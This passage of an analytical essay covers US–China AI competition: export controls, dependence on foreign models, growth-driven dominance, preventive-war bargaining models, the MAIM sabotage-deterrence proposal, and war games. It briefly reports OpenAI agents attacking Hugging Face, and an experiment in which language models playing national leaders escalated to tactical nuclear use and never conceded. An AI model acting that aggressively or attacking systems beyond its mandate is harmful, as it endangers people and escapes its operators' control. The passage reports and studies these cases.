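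Fear of retaliation may already have restrained Washington. According to ETV Bharat, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, China benefited from its position without stopping any shipments.

Refusing to sell is not predation in itself, because no country has a right to another's chips or minerals. The American controls mainly deny China a capability instead of taking something from it. They would become predatory if Washington used them to force unrelated concessions from a country that had no other supplier. China could have used its October rule in the same way.

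AI will probably strengthen the American position first, because it makes chips more valuable. It could later weaken China's position by helping researchers design magnets without rare earths, though factories would take years to adopt them.

### Countries that depend on foreign AI

The November rule also hurt countries that were not its main target. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell nearly 20% the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. Malaysia had attracted 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021.

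Middle powers also fear that they could lose access to the models themselves. Semafor reported that Europe fears becoming dependent on the United States and China, and that the EU's commissioner for digital and frontier technologies described AI capabilities as "strategic assets". The brief American export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed foreign customers that Washington was willing to restrict their access. Sanctions had already disrupted access to ordinary software. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

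Cutting off a country's access to AI can take effect faster than a mineral embargo, because a factory can stockpile a year's supply of magnets but not the future output of a model that runs in another country. The closest thing to a stockpile is an open-weight model running on domestic chips.

Suppose AI from a foreign supplier raises a country's output by 5%. The supplier could demand almost all of that gain in return for continued access. If the country could switch to an open-weight model that provides four fifths of the benefit, the most it should pay falls to 1% of output. Having a weaker model available can therefore help the country even if it never uses that model.

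Heather West of Eurasia Group told Kliment that reliable access is part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. She also thinks coalitions of middle powers could compete in parts of the industry. Canada has land and electricity, for instance, and the Gulf states have capital and, currently, access to chips. But the Gulf's position depends on American export policy.

### Dominance through growth alone

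A state might come to dominate others by growing faster, without attacking or threatening anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if American output had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of about 3%, the American economy would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. AI could produce such gaps much faster.

Normally, a country that is a year ahead of another on the same path gains little. If both grow at 3%, the leader's economy is always 3% larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which growth itself keeps accelerating and output after t years is e^(t²). The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of

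e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

This is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. If a leader's economy were 20 times larger than another country's, spending 3% of it on the military would equal 60% of the smaller country's output. The leader could then ignore almost any objection without having taken anything from anyone.

A one-year lead at any moment equals the factor by which the follower will grow over the next year. A 20-fold lead therefore requires an economy that grows 20-fold in a year, which means doubling about every 12 weeks. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, automated factories take two years to build more factories, which gives a doubling time of about two and a half years. At that rate, a one-year lead would put the leader only 32% ahead. Their robots, which could pay for themselves in six months, might double about twice a year. They point out that fruit flies can double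 their biomass in less than a week, but robots and factories, unlike fruit flies, need chip plants and planning permission. The toy example shows how accelerating growth would widen a gap, but it is not a forecast of the gap's size.

Resource limits could close the gap again. Suppose output can't exceed 100 times its starting level. The leader reaches that limit when it is about 27 times richer than the follower, and the follower catches up a year later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the limits are distant. Solar panels on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use now. But by their calculation, those panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times the known and estimated deposits, so miners would have to turn to much poorer ores.

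The follower can catch up only if resources are still available. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an early leader might secure scarce minerals, buy the best sites for power stations or put solar farms on the high seas and in space. If it claimed most of the common resources during its year ahead, its lead could become permanent. Tight resource limits therefore make dominance through growth alone less likely but increase the temptation to grab territory early.

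Diffusion matters even more in this example. West told Kliment that Chinese models remain four to eight months behind the American frontier. If the whole economy lagged by the same amount, the leader's advantage would be much smaller than in the original illustration:

| Lead | Leader's economy relative to the follower's at t = 1 | At t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 times | 148 times |
| Eight months | 5.9 times | 22 times |
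| Four months | 2.2 times | 4.2 times |

However, a country's economy might lag by more than its AI models do. A country that copies a model within four months may still need years to build the power stations and robot factories needed to use it. The country with the best AI also might not grow fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian states could expand their industry faster if they saved more or ignored environmental rules, and China already has the largest manufacturing sector in the world. The United States could therefore fall behind in manufacturing even if it kept its lead in AI models.

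Trade would spread some of the gains. Suppose the leader's economy is 20 times as large as the rest of the world's, but it pays a fifth of its income for foreign minerals and land. The rest of the world would receive four times as much from the leader as it produces itself, which would raise its share of world income from about 5% to about 24%. Countries with large mineral deposits would do well as long as the leader kept paying. But the rest of the world would then get four fifths of its income from resources that a much stronger state could seize.

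## Whether shifts in power will lead to preventive attack

A state may attack a rival because it expects to be much weaker relative to that rival later. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. Thucydides thought Sparta went to war with Athens for this reason. Athens had taken decades to become strong enough to frighten Sparta, but AI might shift the balance of power between two countries within a few years.

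### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how states that only want to be safe can still frighten each other. When one country arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure that it won't attack them, so they arm too, and everyone may end up less safe. Jervis argued that this security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive weapons look like defensive ones. Defences that can't be used to invade, such as forts, cause little alarm.

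AI looks bad by this standard. A model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can find them in a neighbour's, and outsiders can't see which it is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than missiles. Tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. One of them could even remain confident in weapons that its enemy has already disabled in a secret cyberattack.

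Such disagreements can cause wars. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 10, and a war would cost each 1. If both put their chances of winning at 50%, each expects 4 from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split, which gives them 5 each. But if both put their own chances at 70%, each expects 6 from fighting, and no division of the prize can give both that much.

### Why a coming shift in power can prevent a bargain

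In 1995 James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers was the commitment problem. An agreement can fail because one side will later be strong enough to break it and can't credibly promise not to. Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006 and showed how large, rapid shifts in power can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

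Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute a sea route that earns 1 a year. Each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so owning the route forever is worth 10. A war would settle ownership permanently and cost the declining state 1. Each state has an even chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. The rising state makes the offers.

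If the rising state's chance of winning will be 80% next year, the declining state could then expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from a war, and the rising state will offer it no more than that. Even if the rising state also gives up all of this year's income to avoid war, its offer is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The declining state expects more than that from attacking now, so it attacks.

Both states would do better by sharing the route equally forever, which is worth 5 to each. The rising state might sincerely promise this, but nothing would make it keep the promise next year.

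| Rising state's chance of winning next year | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 60% | 4 | 3.7 | War |
| 80% | 4 | 1.9 | War |

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning a war grew from 50% to 80% by five percentage points a year, it could make an offer each year that the declining state would accept, and the same total shift would happen peacefully.

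A high enough cost of war also prevents an attack. If war costs the declining state more than 4, fighting is worth less than 1 to it, so giving it a year's income is enough to keep the peace, however far power shifts.

An attack is much less attractive if it only delays the rival. Suppose the winner could keep the route for just three years before the loser recovered. Winning would then be worth 2.7 instead of 10, and fighting now would be worth about 0.4. The declining state would do better to accept this year's income and keep the peace.

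### How likely is an attack?

People who disagree about the danger of a war over AI usually disagree about one of these quantities. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI lists the main variables from a later version, which RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This last belief is dangerous because a leader who is sure that war is coming disregards the peaceful offer and compares only the 4 from fighting now with the 1 from fighting next year.

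Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The sea-route example suggests why. A state that expects its chance of winning to fall from 50% to 20% will fight only if war costs it less than 4. A leader that expects its chance to fall from 80% to 50% will fight at any cost below 7, because it has more to lose. AGI might also reduce the leader's cost of attacking. In the present race, Washington could therefore be at least as likely to attack as Beijing.

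The closest precedent, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, is fairly reassuring. Some Americans called for war before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, but President Truman did not attack. He had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, so even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon did not ensure victory without heavy losses.

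Governments have attacked nuclear programmes in countries that could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Such attacks can fail to stop a programme. Saddam Hussein responded to the 1981 bombing with a larger and more secret weapons programme. An AI project might recover faster than Iraq's programme did, since its researchers could keep copies of their software elsewhere. This record supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the risk of preventive attack between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. It suggests a higher risk for a country without them that tried to build AGI against a superpower's wishes.

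RAND found that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a durable first-mover advantage. Import AI points out that researchers who convince governments that AI will be extremely powerful may therefore make an attack more likely, even though governments need that information to regulate AI well.

### Would nuclear weapons still prevent a war?

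In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still deter war, because even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

A disarming strike would be hard even for an attacker that rarely missed. Suppose a country keeps its nuclear weapons at 300 separate sites, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have only about a 5% chance of destroying all 300, and on average three would survive. Even with a 99.9% chance at each site, the attacker would have a 26% chance of missing at least one. These figures assume that failures are independent. A single flaw that disabled every launcher would make the attacker's task much easier, so a careful defender would use several kinds of weapons and control systems.

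If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons reduce the danger of a preventive attack, because a nuclear state has less reason to fear invasion if it falls behind, and it would risk its own destruction by starting a war to prevent that. But nuclear weapons may do little against threats short of invasion. Fearon warns that AGI could enable mass subversion, meaning campaigns that undermine a society's cohesion. The Chinese Communist Party might fear such campaigns almost as much as an invasion, and it could hardly respond to propaganda with a nuclear strike.

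Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, adds in the same collection that leaders might attack because they believe a rival is about to achieve a disarming first strike, even if no such strike is possible. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of such a strike could also make states quicker to use force in a crisis. A weaker state might try to protect its deterrent by letting machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automatic retaliation would make a first strike less tempting, but it could also turn a false alarm into a nuclear war.

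So far, leaders don't seem to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best models. Trump's remark in November that "Whoever wins SI wins" suggests otherwise, but he made it the day after a friendly summit, and a leader who thinks war is inevitable doesn't behave that way.

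### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps favors a faster and more open race, which she argues would shorten the period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have progressed. She also expects AGI to serve as "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

Her argument addresses wars that start because both sides expect to win. Transparency would help prevent these, since two states that agree on the odds can find a division that both prefer to fighting. But faster shifts in power make the commitment problem worse. In the sea-route example, both states knew the odds exactly, yet a shift of 30 percentage points caused a war when it took one year, though not when it took six. Transparency could also remove the hope that had kept a declining state from attacking. Transparency without faster shifts in power would be safer, and the incident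 channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September is a small step towards that.

Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, for example by monitoring whether each side keeps an agreement. This would help more because it would address the commitment problem directly, but it would probably come too late to prevent a war over who gets AGI first.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

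The best-known plan for keeping the peace relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

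Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would have good reason to stop it. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it might be able to dominate everyone else. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those failed, attack data centres physically. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that superpowers already face this threat.

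MAIM would keep the peace by preventing the shift in power. If every state knew that a bid for dominance would fail, none would try, and none would need to attack. To keep this balance stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside the centres.

Detection is one weakness of the plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that AGI is developed inside commercial clouds, where it is extraordinarily difficult to monitor. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's data and staff, could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, and it would also have to predict what a project was about to achieve.

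Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose a rival's project has a 5% chance of being close to a decisive breakthrough in a given year. Suppose also that an intelligence agency would notice 90% of the time when the project was close, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when it was not. Each alarm would then have only a 32% chance of being right, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

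There is also no obvious point at which to attack. A nuclear explosion is a single event, but a developer can add chips and automate research gradually, and each step may seem too small to justify a war. Delaney replies in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which violation of NATO airspace would lead to a shot, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that none would. Small acts of sabotage could also warn a rival that it was close to a limit. This is a reasonable answer if both sides interpret the sabotage correctly, but a state might mistake a small cyberattack for the start of a larger war, or not notice it at all.

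Mazarr argues that the threat of physical attack isn't credible either, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that computing power is still very concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. Both could be right, because interrupting one training run might require attacks on only a few sites, while keeping a superpower from building advanced AI for years would require attacks on many more. As the sea-route example showed, an attack is worth much less if it only delays the rival. Covert sabotage might still be worthwhile because the attacker would lose much less than in a war.

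It is also unclear who would deter whom. Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to block their attack. That would give it a reason to race faster and in secret. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had already warned that the plan could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Mazarr repeats that warning.

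His most basic objection is that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first. MAIM would instead require both sides to be ready to strike before the other had attacked anyone.

Delaney divides the plan's prediction into three claims and gives each a rough probability. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months and, if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims are true.

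The same guesses imply a 17% chance that China acts and the United States doesn't back down. This conflicts less than it seems to with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely, because Delaney expects cyberattacks to be much more likely than missile strikes. His 70% may also be too high, because China might expect to catch up quickly by copying and, as he notes, influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence.

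Cyber sabotage of AI projects therefore seems plausible, but openly threatening missile strikes would add a lot of danger and little extra restraint. Even secret sabotage could escalate by mistake. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese government could easily have mistaken the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

### Making an attack pointless

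Mueller describes two alternatives to threatening retaliation. A state can protect its projects so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed, or it can offer reassurances and rewards that make peace more attractive.

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes the protective approach. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whoever gets ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Losing the lead is less frightening if a country can survive being behind for a while. In the sea-route example, this is like reducing next year's shift from 80% to 55%.

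Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is similar but includes more diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would spread out and protect its data centres, strengthen its cybersecurity and prepare society to keep working during an attack. The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually, with different abilities improving at different times. METR's findings at Anthropic make it easier to imagine that AI could soon automate AI research, in which case the change may be too fast for these preparations.

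These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether to protect data centres. Under MAIM, a state should leave its AI projects vulnerable, because rivals who know they can stop a project have less reason to panic. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. Under Rideout, a state should protect its projects, because vulnerability invites attack. Anthropic's move to isolated computers, meant to prevent theft, will probably also make its models harder to sabotage. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep tightening security, so a balance that depends on weak security is unlikely to last.

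Protection is still subject to the security dilemma. A data centre deep underground is hard to attack, but if the model inside could help its owner disarm a rival, the rival would find that protection threatening. Missile defence caused the same problem in the Cold War, because a country that struck first could use it to block retaliation. Protection is safest when both sides have it and neither is far ahead.

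### Can a leader promise not to trample others?

The remaining approach is for the leading state to convince others that it wouldn't abuse its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might do this if it seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others. They call it "trampling" when a state uses such a lead to threaten another country's survival.

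They doubt that AI will ever give anyone a decisive advantage, but China might attack if it believed otherwise. In their model, a rival weighs the harm from a preventive war against the risk of being trampled. Suppose that a war would do China 30 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100. China should then attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30%. If it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get one first and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to trample China, the overall chance is 21%, and China doesn't attack. If China became certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, the overall chance would rise to 60%. To prevent a war, Washington would then have to convince China that the chance of the United States using its advantage this way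 was no more than 30%.

A partly convincing promise may therefore be enough while China is uncertain, but not once American dominance seems assured. Patell and Guest give two reasons why a country's promises become less credible as its power grows. Penalties that matter to the country today might be trivial once it has overwhelming power. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones.

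Sacrifices made to show goodwill don't solve this problem. The United States could scrap some of its missiles, for example, but a government that planned to trample China would do the same to avoid being attacked first, so China could not tell which kind of government it faced. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because it falls only on a government that breaks the promise. But if trampling China were worth 50 to the United States, a penalty of 10 would not prevent it. Damage to America's reputation is probably too small a penalty, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival.

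Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike. The law would need careful wording. One earlier bill would have covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might not meet either condition.

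More speculative measures would penalize the United States for breaking its promise or prevent it from doing so. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that it would lose them if it attacked anyone. It could build weapons that work only after an enemy attack, or link important systems to a mechanism that disables them if the United States strikes first. Each idea has serious problems. A country with overwhelming power might recapture its chips by force or secretly build weapons without the restrictions, and an enemy might falsely trigger the mechanism to disable American defences.

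Recent events make even the modest measures harder. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon would resist a model that refused to help violate another country's sovereignty, and the appeals court's ruling would probably let it exclude that model's developer. Chinese officials looking for evidence of American intentions could also point to the capture of Venezuela's leader in January.

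But Patell and Guest's stronger claim is that even small increases in trust can matter when a rival is close to its threshold for attacking. In the example, if China put the chance of American dominance at 60%, reducing its estimate of American hostility from 60% to 40% would lower the danger of trampling from 36% to 24%, which would be enough to prevent a war. Regular diplomacy might achieve that, and is far easier to arrange than handing over chips.

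### What war games add

Nobody has fought over an AI project, so researchers use games to study how people and machines might behave. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, records a crisis game about rising tensions between China and the United States over Taiwan, in which players from government, the military, industry and academia had to decide how to use a new AI tool. The three also helped compare 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the two countries. The models agreed with the experts on much of the general approach but differed on particular actions, and their choices could be more aggressive. The models also behaved almost the same whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they are a poor substitute for human players, whose characters matter a great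 deal in a crisis.

Newer models have not been cautious in such games. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published an experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear states. They could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. No model ever gave in completely, and when threatened, the models escalated more often than they complied.

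If people reacted to threats as these models did, MAIM would be very dangerous. But 21 games is a small sample, and no real cities were at stake. Payne's results are better evidence against letting language models advise leaders in a crisis than evidence of how human leaders would act.

Other games concern cyberattacks around Taiwan. In *Red Kraken*, a game from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as false sensor data. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The American players spread their defences across both kinds, and the attackers responded by concentrating on West Coast ports. In July 2026, according to Defense One (2026), American lawmakers played a game in which suspected Chinese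 hackers disrupted some transport systems and seemed to preserve access to others for later use. The lawmakers had to decide whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis.

These games show how attackers can exploit a defence that has to cover everything, which is also a problem for Rideout. They don't test whether a government would attack a rival's AI project, because the crisis in both games is about Taiwan.

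*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams lead governments and AI companies, comes closest to testing whether shifts in power lead to preventive attack. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years and reported that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. But they relied on their own observations and did not compare randomly assigned conditions. A more useful experiment would tell some teams that a rival will pull ahead within months and others that the same lead will take six years to build. If the bargaining model is right, the first group should attack much more often.
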